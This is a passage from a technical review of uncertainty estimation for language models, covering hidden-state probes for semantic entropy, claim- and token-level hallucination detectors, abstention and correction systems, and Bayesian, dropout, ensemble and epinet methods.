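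This is good evidence against the simplest shortcut, because the passage doesn't change the type of question. But the passage makes the prompt longer and changes its format, and the researchers report no control with an irrelevant passage. The 26% is also hard to interpret, since they elsewhere report the same model's accuracy on TriviaQA as 65%.

### The question or the model?

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) give a general version of this objection in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*. A hidden state contains information about the question, such as its subject and form, and about the model, such as whether it has learned the relevant fact. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, Llama 3 8B got nearly everything right in some subjects and nearly everything wrong in others. A predictor could score well there by recognising the subject, without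 any information about whether the model knows the particular fact.

To correct for this, they estimate how well a predictor would do from the question alone and subtract that from its full performance. They conclude that existing methods rely heavily on the question, although the methods they studied predict correctness, not semantic entropy.

The objection that a probe may only detect features of the question is partly weaker for semantic entropy. Almost any model gives varied answers to an open-ended question, so a probe that recognises such questions predicts their entropy correctly, though this reveals little about what the particular model knows. One test would be to predict a model's semantic entropy from another model's hidden states. If that worked as well as using the model's own hidden states, the probe would mostly be detecting features of the question.

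Familiarity with the subject is another confounder. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) tested Bielik, a family of Polish language models, on questions about real and invented entities. A measure of how spread out the model's activations were while it processed the prompt separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.98, compared with 0.71 to 0.83 for semantic entropy from five samples. Semantic entropy was better at separating correct answers from wrong ones. A model may recognise a name and still get a detail about it wrong, so a signal that tracks familiarity can be good at detecting invented entities but poor at detecting errors.

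### Detecting wrong answers

Predicting entropy is mainly useful if it helps find errors. Kossen and colleagues compared their probes with otherwise similar probes trained on whether each answer was correct. When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, neither type was generally better. The average difference in AUROC ranged from 2.0 points in favour of the correctness probes to 2.8 points in favour of the semantic entropy probes.

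On datasets the probes had not been trained on, semantic entropy probes outperformed correctness probes in all six comparisons, by 2.2 to 10.5 points. The researchers suggest that correctness probes learn features specific to one dataset, such as which subjects the model is good at. Semantic entropy may transfer better because it is a property of the model's behaviour. Even so, the probes scored lower than semantic entropy computed from ten samples.

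Two studies from 2026 repeated the comparison on newer models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, tested seven models on TriviaQA and on MMLU exam questions without the multiple-choice options. Phillips and colleagues, in the study of selective prediction described earlier, tested four on TriviaQA, BioASQ and a set of medical exam questions. Both read the hidden state at the last prompt token. The table gives the average AUROC for detecting wrong answers:

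| Study | Dataset | Sampled semantic entropy | Semantic entropy probe | Correctness probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phillips, Wu and colleagues | TriviaQA | 0.804 | 0.759 | 0.771 |
| | MMLU | 0.663 | 0.628 | 0.679 |
| Phillips and colleagues | TriviaQA | 0.826 | 0.745 | 0.801 |
| | BioASQ | 0.760 | 0.723 | 0.721 |
| | Medical exams | 0.702 | 0.610 | 0.659 |

Replacing the samples with a probe lowered average AUROC by between 0.035 and 0.092, but the drop varied widely between models. For Gemma 3 4B, the probe almost matched sampling on TriviaQA and BioASQ. For Ministral 8B on the medical questions, the probe scored 0.54, barely better than guessing, while sampling scored 0.77. Each of these scores comes from only 150 test questions, so small differences mean little.

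The correctness probe beat the semantic entropy probe in four of the five rows. But both probes were tested on familiar datasets, so this was not a new test of the most important claim from 2024, that semantic entropy probes do better on unfamiliar ones.

### Predicting the distribution of answers

Phillips, Wu and colleagues also trained a small network to predict the whole distribution of answer meanings from the hidden state at the last prompt token, because a single score doesn't show what the competing answers are. For each of 4,000 training questions, the language model generated 32 answers. An embedding model turned each answer into a vector, which the researchers reduced to 16 numbers. The network learned to model where those vectors fall as a mixture of up to ten bell-shaped distributions.

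They measure the spread of the predicted distribution *q* with a different entropy, which has an exact formula for such mixtures:

H₂ = −ln ∫ q(z)² dz.

For separate clusters, the integral becomes the sum of the squared probabilities, which is the chance that two independent answers have the same meaning. With the earlier shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, that chance is 0.46 and H₂ is 0.78 nats, compared with 0.90 for ordinary entropy.

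As an error detector, the network scored 0.708 on TriviaQA and 0.623 on MMLU, close to the 0.699 and 0.647 from measuring the spread of the 32 sampled vectors directly. But it did worse on both datasets than the much simpler semantic entropy probe. It transferred fairly well between the datasets. In tests on three models, training on one dataset and testing on the other lowered the AUROC by 0.04 to 0.05 on average.

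Its main attraction is that it can also score the answer the model writes, which could flag an unlikely guess after the model has made it. The score separated a model's own answers from answers to unrelated questions with AUROCs of about 0.90 to 0.99, but separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of only 0.52 to 0.62. The network can identify roughly what kind of answer fits a question, but not which of several plausible answers is correct.

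The experiment also gives some idea of how much information about spread the prompt's hidden state contains. The rank correlation between predicted and sampled spread averaged 0.60 for Ministral 8B, 0.42 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.32 for Qwen3 4B. Making the network wider or deeper barely improved error detection, so the researchers concluded that the hidden state was the limit.

Their own results for Qwen3 4B suggest otherwise. The simple probe detected that model's errors on TriviaQA with an AUROC of 0.783, compared with 0.699 for the network, so the state held useful information that the network did not extract. Learning a 16-dimensional distribution from 4,000 questions may be too hard. Combining the states from three layers raised the average AUROC by less than 0.02 for the other two models and lowered it by 0.03 for Qwen.

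*Beyond Tokens* (2026) predicts the probability of one particular meaning from hidden states, rather than the entropy across meanings. It uses this prediction to speed up generation in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects it. For a system that has already written a claim, this probability would be more directly useful than entropy because it measures how likely the model was to make that claim.

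### Using more than one hidden state

Other single-pass methods combine signals from several tokens or layers. In *Efficient Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-based Entity Linking in Tabular Data*, Bono, Belotti and Palmonari (2025) used a language model to match names in tables to entries in a knowledge base, and trained a regression model to predict the entropy of ten runs from one run. The regression model's inputs included the token entropy and the highest token probability at each of the first ten generated tokens.

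Across five models, the predictions generally identified unreliable answers better than perplexity did, a standard score based on the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, but not as well as the actual ten-run entropy. Accuracy levelled off after training on 10 to 20% of the 2,000 examples. Signals from the generated tokens were generally more informative than those from the end of the prompt. The task may favour the generated tokens, because the model chooses from a list of candidates and its first few tokens often reveal the choice. Adding signals from intermediate layers helped substantially when the researchers used only the prompt, but hardly at all once they had the generated tokens.

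Bu, Zou and colleagues (2026) use no training labels in *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models*. For each generated token, they measure how similar each layer's hidden state is to the final layer's, and find the layer where the similarity curve bends most sharply. One score rewards stability before the bend. Another, the average slope after the bend, is meant to reward quick and steady convergence.

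The second score captures less than its description suggests, because it gives a curve that wavers on the way up the same score as one that rises smoothly. The final state's similarity to itself is always 1, so the average slope is (1 − s)/(L − τ), where *s* is the similarity at the bend, τ is the layer of the bend and *L* is the number of layers.

With Qwen 7B, the method's AUROC for detecting wrong answers was nevertheless 2.8 to 6.5 points higher than that of semantic entropy on four question-answering datasets, and computation time fell from about 25 hours to one on some of them. But the researchers didn't fit the method's scores to the spread of sampled meanings, so its success at detecting errors provides little evidence about whether hidden states encode semantic entropy.

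### Does the model use this information?

A successful probe shows that a simple formula can extract information from a hidden state, but not that later layers use that information. Researchers can test whether they do through activation steering, which involves changing the hidden state while the model is running and seeing whether its behaviour changes.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examines models that answer a question and then rate their confidence. The evidence suggests that the model computes its confidence around the time it finishes the answer, before the request for a rating appears, and retrieves the stored result later. The ratings also reflected more than the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

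*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) steered models at the last prompt token and compared how often they declined to answer. The researchers built the steering vectors from the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining. This makes the result harder to interpret, because steering with these vectors could change the decision to abstain without changing a separate estimate of uncertainty.

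Both experiments concern confidence in an answer, which is related to semantic entropy but not the same. A direct test of whether the model uses semantic entropy would shift the hidden state along the probe's weights *w* and check whether the sampled answers became more varied or the model abstained more often. Kossen and colleagues showed that semantic entropy can be partly read from hidden states, but they changed the prompt rather than the hidden state, so their results don't show whether the model uses it.

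## How do added detectors flag errors while the text is being written?

A developer can train a detector on whether the model's statements are false, as with the correctness probes, and run it while the model writes. The detector then estimates the probability of error rather than semantic entropy. Later work followed two designs from 2025. One adds a small network that scores each claim, and the other scores every token.

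### A head that scores claims

In *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) added an uncertainty head to existing language models. They trained only the head, so adding it doesn't change the text the model generates.

Most of the head's input consists of attention weights. When a language model processes a token, each of its attention heads gives the earlier tokens weights that determine how much information it takes from each. The uncertainty head receives the weights for the last few tokens. Two previous tokens worked best for Mistral 7B, the main model in the tests. Mistral has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, so this gives up to 2,048 weights per token. The uncertainty head also receives the log-probabilities of the most likely next tokens. It then works in four steps:

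1. A small network compresses each token's inputs into a shorter vector.
2. The head adds a learned marker to each vector that indicates whether the token belongs to the claim it is scoring.
3. A transformer encoder, made of one or two layers similar to those in a language model, combines information from across the text.
4. The head averages the results over the claim's tokens, and a classifier turns the average into a score between 0 and 1.

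Another model must first split the text into claims, so the head can score a claim only once it is complete. The researchers also released heads that score individual tokens without this step.

The training data came from Mistral's answers to 3,300 prompts asking for biographies. GPT-4o split the answers into 57,671 claims and labelled each one supported, unsupported or too general to judge. Labelling a set of this size cost about $100. The labels rely on GPT-4o's own knowledge, so some of them will be wrong.

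Shelmanov and colleagues measure performance by the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC). Precision is the share of flagged claims that are false, and recall is the share of false claims that the detector flags. A perfect detector scores 1, and random flagging scores the share of claims that are false. The table gives the results for Mistral:

| Domain | Random flagging | Best unsupervised method | Best earlier supervised method | Uncertainty head |
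|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Artworks | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Cities | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Inventions | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Landmarks | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Books | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Events | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Movies | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.47 |

The head was trained only on biographies, and it scores lower in every other domain. Part of this drop comes from the metric, because random flagging scores lower when the text contains fewer errors. Mistral made fewer mistakes about movies than about people, so the head's score of 0.47 on movies is nearly five times that of random flagging, compared with just over twice for biographies. Adding training texts from other domains raised the scores by at most 0.02. A head trained on English biographies that Gemma 2 9B wrote also worked in Russian, Chinese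 and German, where it beat the best unsupervised method by 0.09 to 0.13. The study did not compare the head with semantic entropy.

Hidden states, which the semantic entropy probes use, were a worse input than attention weights. On a validation set of biographies, uncertainty heads scored 0.64 with attention weights and token probabilities, 0.58 with hidden states alone, and 0.59 with all three. Heads that used hidden states began to overfit after one to three passes through the training data. Shelmanov and colleagues suggest this is because hidden states contain a lot of information about the subject of the text. *Gaokerena* (Ghassabi, Baradaran Kashani and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless used only hidden states for the uncertainty heads of its Persian medical models.

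The head has about 10 million parameters and adds 4.9% to Mistral's running time, not counting the time needed to extract the claims.

### A detector that scores every token

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect false entities, such as names, dates and citations. An entity occupies particular tokens, so a detector can flag it as soon as the model writes it, without waiting for the claim to end.

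The training data came from five language models, which wrote long answers to factual prompts on subjects such as law, medicine and history. Claude 4 Sonnet picked out the entities in each answer, searched the web for evidence and labelled each entity "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". A real date attached to the wrong event should count as "not supported". The researchers treated the last two labels as errors. They trained their main detectors on about 25,000 answers, including some short ones to trivia questions.

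The simpler detector is a linear probe that uses the same formula as the semantic entropy probe but runs at every token. It reads the hidden state 95% of the way through the model, which is layer 76 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. The other version also trains LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights in the layers before the probe, so that the hidden states contain more useful information about errors.

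Not every token in a false entity is wrong. If a model writes "born in 2002" and the year should be 2001, only the last digits are an error. The training loss therefore combines a term for individual tokens with a term for each entity's highest-scoring token:

L = (1 − ω) Σᵢ wᵢ BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σₛ BCE(yₛ, max pᵢ).

The first sum covers all tokens, and the second covers the labelled entities, taking the maximum over each entity's tokens. BCE stands for binary cross-entropy, which is −ln p for a false item and −ln(1 − p) for a true one. The weight wᵢ is 10 inside an entity and 1 elsewhere, and ω rises from 0 to 1 during training.

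Suppose the detector gives the four tokens "born", "in", "20" and "02" scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. If the entity is false, the token term is 7.01 before weighting, mostly because of the three low scores, while the entity term is only 0.11. If the entity is true, the entity term is 2.30 because a single high score is enough to cause a false alarm. Early in training, the token term gives the detector a training signal at every position. Later, the entity term lets it give high scores only to the tokens that reveal the error.

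LoRA adapters also change what the language model writes. To limit this, the researchers can add a penalty on the KL divergence between the adapted and original models, which measures how far their next-token probabilities differ. They compared several versions on Llama 3.1 8B. In the table, the win rate is how often GPT-4.1 preferred the adapted model's answers to the original's:

| Version | AUROC on long answers | Win rate | Accuracy on MMLU exam questions |
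|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, model unchanged | 0.854 | 50.0% | 70.9% |
| LoRA, no penalty | 0.894 | 35.9% | 63.4% |
| LoRA, weak language-modelling penalty | 0.894 | 34.4% | 67.4% |
| LoRA, KL penalty | 0.890 | 52.8% | 71.2% |

Most published LoRA results use the weak language-modelling penalty, which made the 8B model's answers noticeably worse. With the KL penalty, the answers were about as good as the original model's and AUROC fell by only 0.004, so a version that preserves answer quality would detect errors nearly as well.

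### How well the token detector works

An entity's score is the highest score of any of its tokens. The detectors did not train on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, or on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. As MATH solutions contain no entities to label, the researchers used the highest token score in the whole solution. The table gives the AUROC for detecting errors:

| Test | Model | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
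|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | Llama 8B | 0.742 | 0.719 | 0.854 | 0.894 |
| | Llama 70B | 0.712 | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| HealthBench (long answers) | Llama 8B | 0.665 | 0.654 | 0.856 | 0.896 |
| | Llama 70B | 0.647 | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | Llama 8B | 0.938 | 0.910 | 0.918 | 0.965 |
| | Llama 70B | 0.842 | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| MATH | Llama 8B | 0.782 | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.885 |
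| | Llama 70B | 0.689 | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

The detectors have a large advantage on long text. For the 8B model, the advantage is much smaller on short answers and mathematics. Token entropy beats the linear probe on TriviaQA, and semantic entropy narrowly beats it on MATH. The TriviaQA scores are higher than in the studies described earlier, partly because Obeso and colleagues kept only questions that the model got right in all five attempts or in none.

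The comparison on long text puts semantic entropy at a disadvantage. Obeso and colleagues cut the text just before each entity, sampled ten short continuations and computed the entropy over their meanings. As with biographies, the continuations can differ because the model could mention several true things at that point. The researchers did not test Farquhar and colleagues' remedy of asking a new question about each claim, which might work better.

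Even the LoRA detector misses many errors. With a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of true entities, it caught 72% of the false entities in the 70B model's LongFact answers and 68% in the 8B model's. In a text with 50 true entities and 10 false ones, a detector with that threshold and 70% recall would flag seven false entities and five true ones, so five of its twelve warnings would be mistaken.

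Adding layers to the probe has produced mixed results. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, replaced the linear probe with a small multi-layer network and reported that AUROC on LongFact rose from 0.90 to 0.95. But recall at a 10% false-alarm rate rose only from 0.69 to 0.70, and AUROC on HealthBench fell slightly. The paper also gives identical figures for accuracy and AUROC, which suggests a reporting error.

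All these scores depend on Claude's labels. A person independently checked 50 of them and agreed with 84%. In a larger test, Obeso and colleagues inserted 904 errors into rewritten Wikipedia passages. Claude caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the entities it checked in the unchanged text.

Claude missed the other 175 errors because it never picked them out as entities. It correctly labelled every inserted error that it did pick out. The AUROC figures cover only the entities Claude picked out, so they leave out any errors it overlooked. The rule for insufficient evidence could also reward a detector for flagging obscure entities, even if they are correct.

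### Stopping the answer

Obeso and colleagues also tested whether a detector could make a model abstain. They used LoRA detectors trained with the KL penalty and evaluated them on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that these models mostly get wrong. The system checks the score of each token as the model writes. If any score exceeds a threshold, the system stops the answer and replaces it with a statement such as "I don't know".

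With a threshold of 0.5, Llama 3.3 70B attempted 19.1% of the questions instead of 76.1%, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 27.9% to 50.4%. Multiplying the two rates gives the number of right and wrong answers. The table does this for all five models, per 1,000 questions:

| Model | Right answers, before → after | Wrong answers, before → after | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
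| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 → 11 | 81 → 11 | 46% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 212 → 96 | 549 → 95 | 55% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 55 → 29 | 240 → 47 | 48% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 54 → 21 | 544 → 71 | 61% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 44 → 13 | 750 → 99 | 71% |

The detector removed 80 to 87% of the wrong answers, but also about half or more of the right ones. Obeso and colleagues consider this loss too large for practical use. A higher threshold would keep more of the right answers but let more errors through. Losing right answers would be easier to accept where a wrong answer does much more harm than no answer.

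This rule works only for short answers. If a detector wrongly flags 10% of true entities and a text contains 50 of them, the chance of no false alarms is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, if the alarms are independent. The rule would therefore stop nearly every long answer, even one with no errors.

### Correcting the answer

In a long answer, a system can deal with each doubtful claim separately. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, built such a system for Gemma 3 12B. One probe finds the tokens that make up a factual claim, and another estimates the probability that the claim is false. If that probability exceeds 0.7, the system prompts the model, in a separate context, to keep, retract or correct the claim. It then inserts the response into the answer, and the model continues from there.

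The second probe had an AUROC of 0.94 on text in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had already marked the claims. In live use, where the first probe had to find the claims, 85% of the flags were right, but the system caught only 56% of the false claims. The model then corrected 22% of the caught errors, retracted 36% and handled the remaining 42% badly.

The complete system still reduced false claims by 58%. Corrections and retractions accounted for only 13 percentage points. Another 10 came from further training, which used probe scores as rewards, and 35 came from the effect of the inserted corrections on the rest of the answer. The model apparently wrote more carefully after a correction. The average number of claims fell only from 63.6 to 59.1, so the improvement did not come mainly from making fewer claims. Gemini both labelled the training data and graded the results, so any consistent mistakes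 it makes would affect both.

A system that intervenes during generation has to detect errors quickly. *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026) combines activations from several layers into a running risk score, which crosses its threshold within about 1.2 tokens of the start of a factual error. Its AUROC of 0.755 was only slightly above the 0.741 for semantic entropy from five samples, so its main advantage is speed. *Token-Guard* (2026) intervenes earlier by scoring candidate tokens during decoding and keeping only those that pass a threshold.

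However, scores from single tokens can be unstable. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict harmful responses and mathematical errors from the hidden states of reasoning models. When a probe used one token at a time, its score changed by an average of 0.26 between consecutive tokens, on a scale of 0 to 1. Combining information from all the tokens so far gave a much steadier signal and raised the average AUROC for harmful responses from 0.72 to over 0.91.

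Those probes predict a property of the whole response, so they can reasonably use all of its text. But a false date occupies only a few tokens, and averaging over a long answer would hide it. Prasad and colleagues' method, which first finds the claim and then reads all its tokens, is a reasonable compromise.

Some detectors check the text against a source rather than against the facts. When a model answers from retrieved documents, *CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) flags tokens that the documents appear to have had little influence on. The flagged text may still be true.

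### Error labels and entropy labels

The main advantage of training on errors is that a detector can learn to catch mistakes the model makes every time, which semantic entropy misses. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that most uncertainty methods for language models have the same weakness, because they measure whether outputs are consistent, not whether they are correct.

Error labels require someone to establish what is true. Entropy labels need no correct answers, but they describe one model, so a new model needs new samples. Developers can reuse error labels across models because those labels describe a text. Obeso and colleagues trained a detector for Mistral Small 24B on text written by Llama 3.1 8B, and its AUROC was within 0.02 of that of a detector trained on Mistral's own text.

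It is less clear which kind of label transfers better to new subjects. Kossen and colleagues found that semantic entropy probes did better than correctness probes on unfamiliar datasets of short questions. Obeso and colleagues' detectors, which were trained on errors, kept their accuracy on medical answers and did well on mathematics. The variety of their training data may explain this, since probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long text than probes trained on long text. The study doesn't settle the question because it compared the detectors with sampled semantic entropy but not with semantic entropy probes.

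A high error score also doesn't necessarily mean the model is uncertain. Obeso and colleagues found that a detector attached to one model could find errors in another model's text, usually with an AUROC within 0.02 to 0.04 of the one it achieved on text from its own model. When Llama reads Gemma's text, Llama's hidden states can't directly record Gemma's uncertainty, so the detector must be using Llama's own knowledge or features of the text, such as a suspiciously precise citation.

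A detector can work without access to the hidden states of the model that wrote the text. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained separate models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to score each token in finished solutions to mathematics problems for errors. On one set of problems, the smallest detector had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 64% on solutions containing errors, compared with 55% for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model about 50 times larger. But the smallest detector raised more false alarms than QwQ-32B, flagging about 5% of the tokens in correct solutions.

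Error scores are not automatically calibrated, even though they are meant to represent probabilities. Shelmanov and colleagues, for example, adjusted the weight of false claims in training. If false claims count three times as much as true ones, a well-trained detector will give a score of 0.5 to a claim that has a 25% chance of being false.

Because the two estimates measure different things, a system could use both:

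| Error score | Semantic entropy | Likely situation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The model has a settled answer that is probably right |
| Low | High | The question has several acceptable answers |
| High | Low | The model has learned something false |
| High | High | The model is guessing |

Sampling the model again would not reveal a falsehood the model has learned, but a web search might. If a question has several acceptable answers, the system could give one or ask the user which they want. A detector trained only on errors would treat a learned falsehood and a guess alike.

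## What do earlier uncertainty-aware neural networks offer?

A model's answers can vary because it lacks knowledge or because the question has several good answers, and neither semantic entropy nor an error score distinguishes the two. Researchers studied this distinction for years before large language models existed, mostly with image classifiers and small networks that predict a number. Many of their methods create several versions of a network that all fit the training data and measure how much they disagree. Others try to get similar information from a single network in one pass.

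Almost all of these methods assume a fixed list of possible outputs, such as the ten digits. There is no fixed list of possible meanings, so the methods are harder to apply to language models.

### Splitting entropy into spread and disagreement

Suppose a model has *M* versions, and version *m* gives meaning *c* the probability pₘ(c). The average of these probabilities over the versions is p̄(c). Someone who picks a version at random and samples an answer from it gets meaning *c* with probability p̄(c), so the total uncertainty is the entropy H(p̄).

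The mutual information between the version and the meaning is

I = (1/M) Σ pₘ(c) ln [pₘ(c) / p̄(c)], summed over every version m and every meaning c.

The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so this sum has two parts. The terms containing ln pₘ(c) add up to minus the average entropy of the versions. The terms containing −ln p̄(c) add up to H(p̄), because averaging pₘ(c) over the versions gives p̄(c). Rearranging gives

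H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(pₘ) + I.

Total entropy is therefore the average entropy of the versions plus their disagreement. In *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, Qchohi and Rossi (2026) follow the usual convention of calling the average entropy aleatoric and the disagreement epistemic.

The table applies the formula to two pairs of models, each choosing between two meanings:

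| First model | Second model | Total entropy | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.9 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

The first two models have learned different things, and more data might show which is right. The second two both rate either answer as plausible, which could happen if the question were "Who won the match?" and it could refer to two different matches.

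Semantic entropy from one model cannot distinguish these cases. If a language model gives 0.5/0.5, its semantic entropy is 0.69 nats, whether or not other versions trained on the same data would agree. The first model in the table has a semantic entropy of only 0.33 nats, so its answer looks fairly certain even though an equally good model would give that answer a low probability. Drawing more samples doesn't help, because they all come from the same version.

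Applying the split to meanings requires sampling several answers from each version and clustering them all together, so that the clusters match across versions. With five versions and ten answers each, the clustering algorithm described earlier needs up to 1,225 comparisons. Small samples also create false disagreement between versions. With three possible meanings, the estimate of a version's entropy from ten answers is about 0.1 nats too low, but the estimate of the total from the pooled fifty is only about 0.02 nats too low. Five identical versions would therefore appear to disagree by about 0.08 nats.

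The two parts also don't always measure what their names suggest. Qchohi and Rossi trained small transformers to infer an arithmetic rule from examples in the prompt, then replaced some of the examples' answers with random numbers. Both parts rose, so the split did not isolate the effect of the noise.

### Bayesian weights

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, rather than the single value per weight of an ordinary network. This distribution, called the posterior, combines a prior distribution with the evidence in the training data. Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a network of practical size, so researchers approximate it.

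In *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015) gave each weight a bell-shaped distribution with its own mean μ and standard deviation σ. At each training step, the algorithm draws a random number ε and uses the weight w = μ + σε. It then adjusts μ and σ to reduce

F = KL[q(w) ‖ P(w)] − E[ln P(D | w)].

Here *q* is the learned distribution, *P*(w) is the prior and *D* is the training data. The first term penalises *q* for differing from the prior, and the second rewards weights that fit the data. If the data hardly constrain a weight, the penalty keeps its distribution wide. Each draw of all the weights gives another version of the network, and the disagreement between these versions' predictions estimates epistemic uncertainty.

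This doubles the number of parameters, so a model with 7 billion weights would need 14 billion, and every draw requires its own pass. The prior is also hard to justify, because few people have beliefs about individual weights. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, describes a default prior that mixes two bell curves with standard deviations of 0.1 and 1.5. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell's *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), which introduced deep ensembles, warns that priors chosen for convenience can lead to unreasonable uncertainty.

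Newer methods need less computation. Qchohi and Rossi used IVON, which learns a distribution over all the weights with about as much computation as ordinary training. They also used a last-layer Laplace approximation, which trains the network normally and then fits a bell-shaped distribution over only the final layer's weights. The Laplace approximation is much easier to add to an existing language model, but every network sampled from it has the same hidden states, so it cannot represent the possibility that different training would have produced different ones.

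### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step, which reduces overfitting. Developers normally turn it off once training ends. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) proposed leaving it on, running the same input *T* times and measuring how much the outputs vary. For a network that predicts a number, the estimated variance is

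Var ≈ 1/τ + (1/T) Σ ŷₜ² − [(1/T) Σ ŷₜ]².

The term 1/τ represents noise in the data, and the rest is the variance of the *T* outputs. If three passes give 2, 3 and 4, that variance is 0.67. For a classifier, one can treat the passes as versions and apply the entropy split.

Gal and Ghahramani proved that training with dropout approximates Bayesian inference in a model called a deep Gaussian process. They trained networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide and had them predict values far beyond the data. The network confidently predicted an absurd value with dropout turned off, and leaving dropout on gave a prediction that was still absurd but had a large estimated uncertainty.

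The method adds no parameters and works on any network trained with dropout. Its main weakness is that the developer chooses the dropout rate. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues argue that any sensible approximation to a posterior must depend on the data, so if nobody tunes the rate to the data, the method is better understood as an ensemble whose members share weights. Raising the rate would tend to increase the measured uncertainty without changing what the model had learned.

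Many large language models are trained without dropout, so switching off their units afterwards may just damage them. If a model supports dropout, the system should keep the same units off for a whole answer. Choosing new units at every token would mix several versions of the model within one sentence, and the system could no longer separate the spread of answers within each version from the disagreement between versions.

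### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues train the same network several times from different random starting weights and average the predicted probabilities. They recommend five networks by default. In their tests, these ensembles matched or beat Monte Carlo dropout, and researchers still use them as a standard comparison for newer methods. Each member gives its own probabilities, so the entropy split applies directly. But five networks need about five times as much storage, and about five times as much computation to train and run.

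A common objection is that ensemble members trained on the same data share the same errors. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained every member on the full dataset, so only the starting weights and the order of the examples differed. If the data repeat a falsehood, all five members may learn it, in which case their disagreement about it will be close to zero.

Giving each member its own random resample of the data, the obvious remedy, made the results worse. Each member then learns from only about 63% of the distinct examples. Resampling would also do little about common falsehoods. If a false statement appears in ten documents, the chance that a resample leaves out all ten is about 1 in 22,000.

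Ensembles, like semantic entropy, miss errors that a model has learned firmly. Disagreement among an ensemble's members can fairly be read as measuring only how much the answer still depends on which version of the model training happens to produce. On that reading, low disagreement is correct if more data of the same kind would not change the answer, even if the answer is wrong.

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, question whether disagreement between ensemble members adds anything. They tested ensembles of five image classifiers on familiar and unfamiliar pictures. The members disagreed more about the unfamiliar pictures, but each member was also less certain on its own. When familiar and unfamiliar pictures had the same average uncertainty per member, the members disagreed almost equally about both. A single larger network gave the same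 benefits as an ensemble.

If this holds for language, one model's semantic entropy may already provide most of the information that disagreement would give about unfamiliar questions. But the study did not test whether disagreement separates ignorance from ambiguity. Most photographs in these datasets have one correct label, so ambiguity was less of a problem than it is with questions people ask a chatbot.

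### Epinets

An ensemble repeats the whole network for every version, whereas an epinet repeats only a small part. Osband and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the design in *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021). The output is

f(x, z) = base(x) + epinet(h(x), z),

where *h*(x) is the base network's hidden features and *z* is a random vector. Each value of *z* gives a different version. Part of the epinet has fixed random weights, which make the versions differ, and training teaches the other part to cancel those differences where there is enough data. Disagreement should then remain where data are scarce. The large base network runs once, and only the small epinet runs again for each *z*.

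Osband and colleagues judge such networks by their joint predictions, which are probabilities for several outcomes together. Joint predictions distinguish the two pairs of models in the earlier table, whereas the probabilities for a single answer are 0.5/0.5 for both pairs. Suppose someone picks one model from a pair at random and samples its answer to the same question twice. The two answers match with probability 0.5 for the pair that agrees and 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 for the pair that disagrees. The paper reports that epinets made better joint predictions than ensembles of hundreds of networks, with far less computation.

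An epinet could be attached to a network that predicts the distribution of meanings from a hidden state, such as the one Phillips, Wu and colleagues trained. The large model would process the prompt once, and the epinet would then produce many versions of the predicted distribution with little computation. However, the predictor learns from the language model's own sampled answers, so disagreement between the versions would measure the predictor's uncertainty about what the language model will answer, not the language model's uncertainty about the world.

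### Distance-aware networks and Gaussian-process layers

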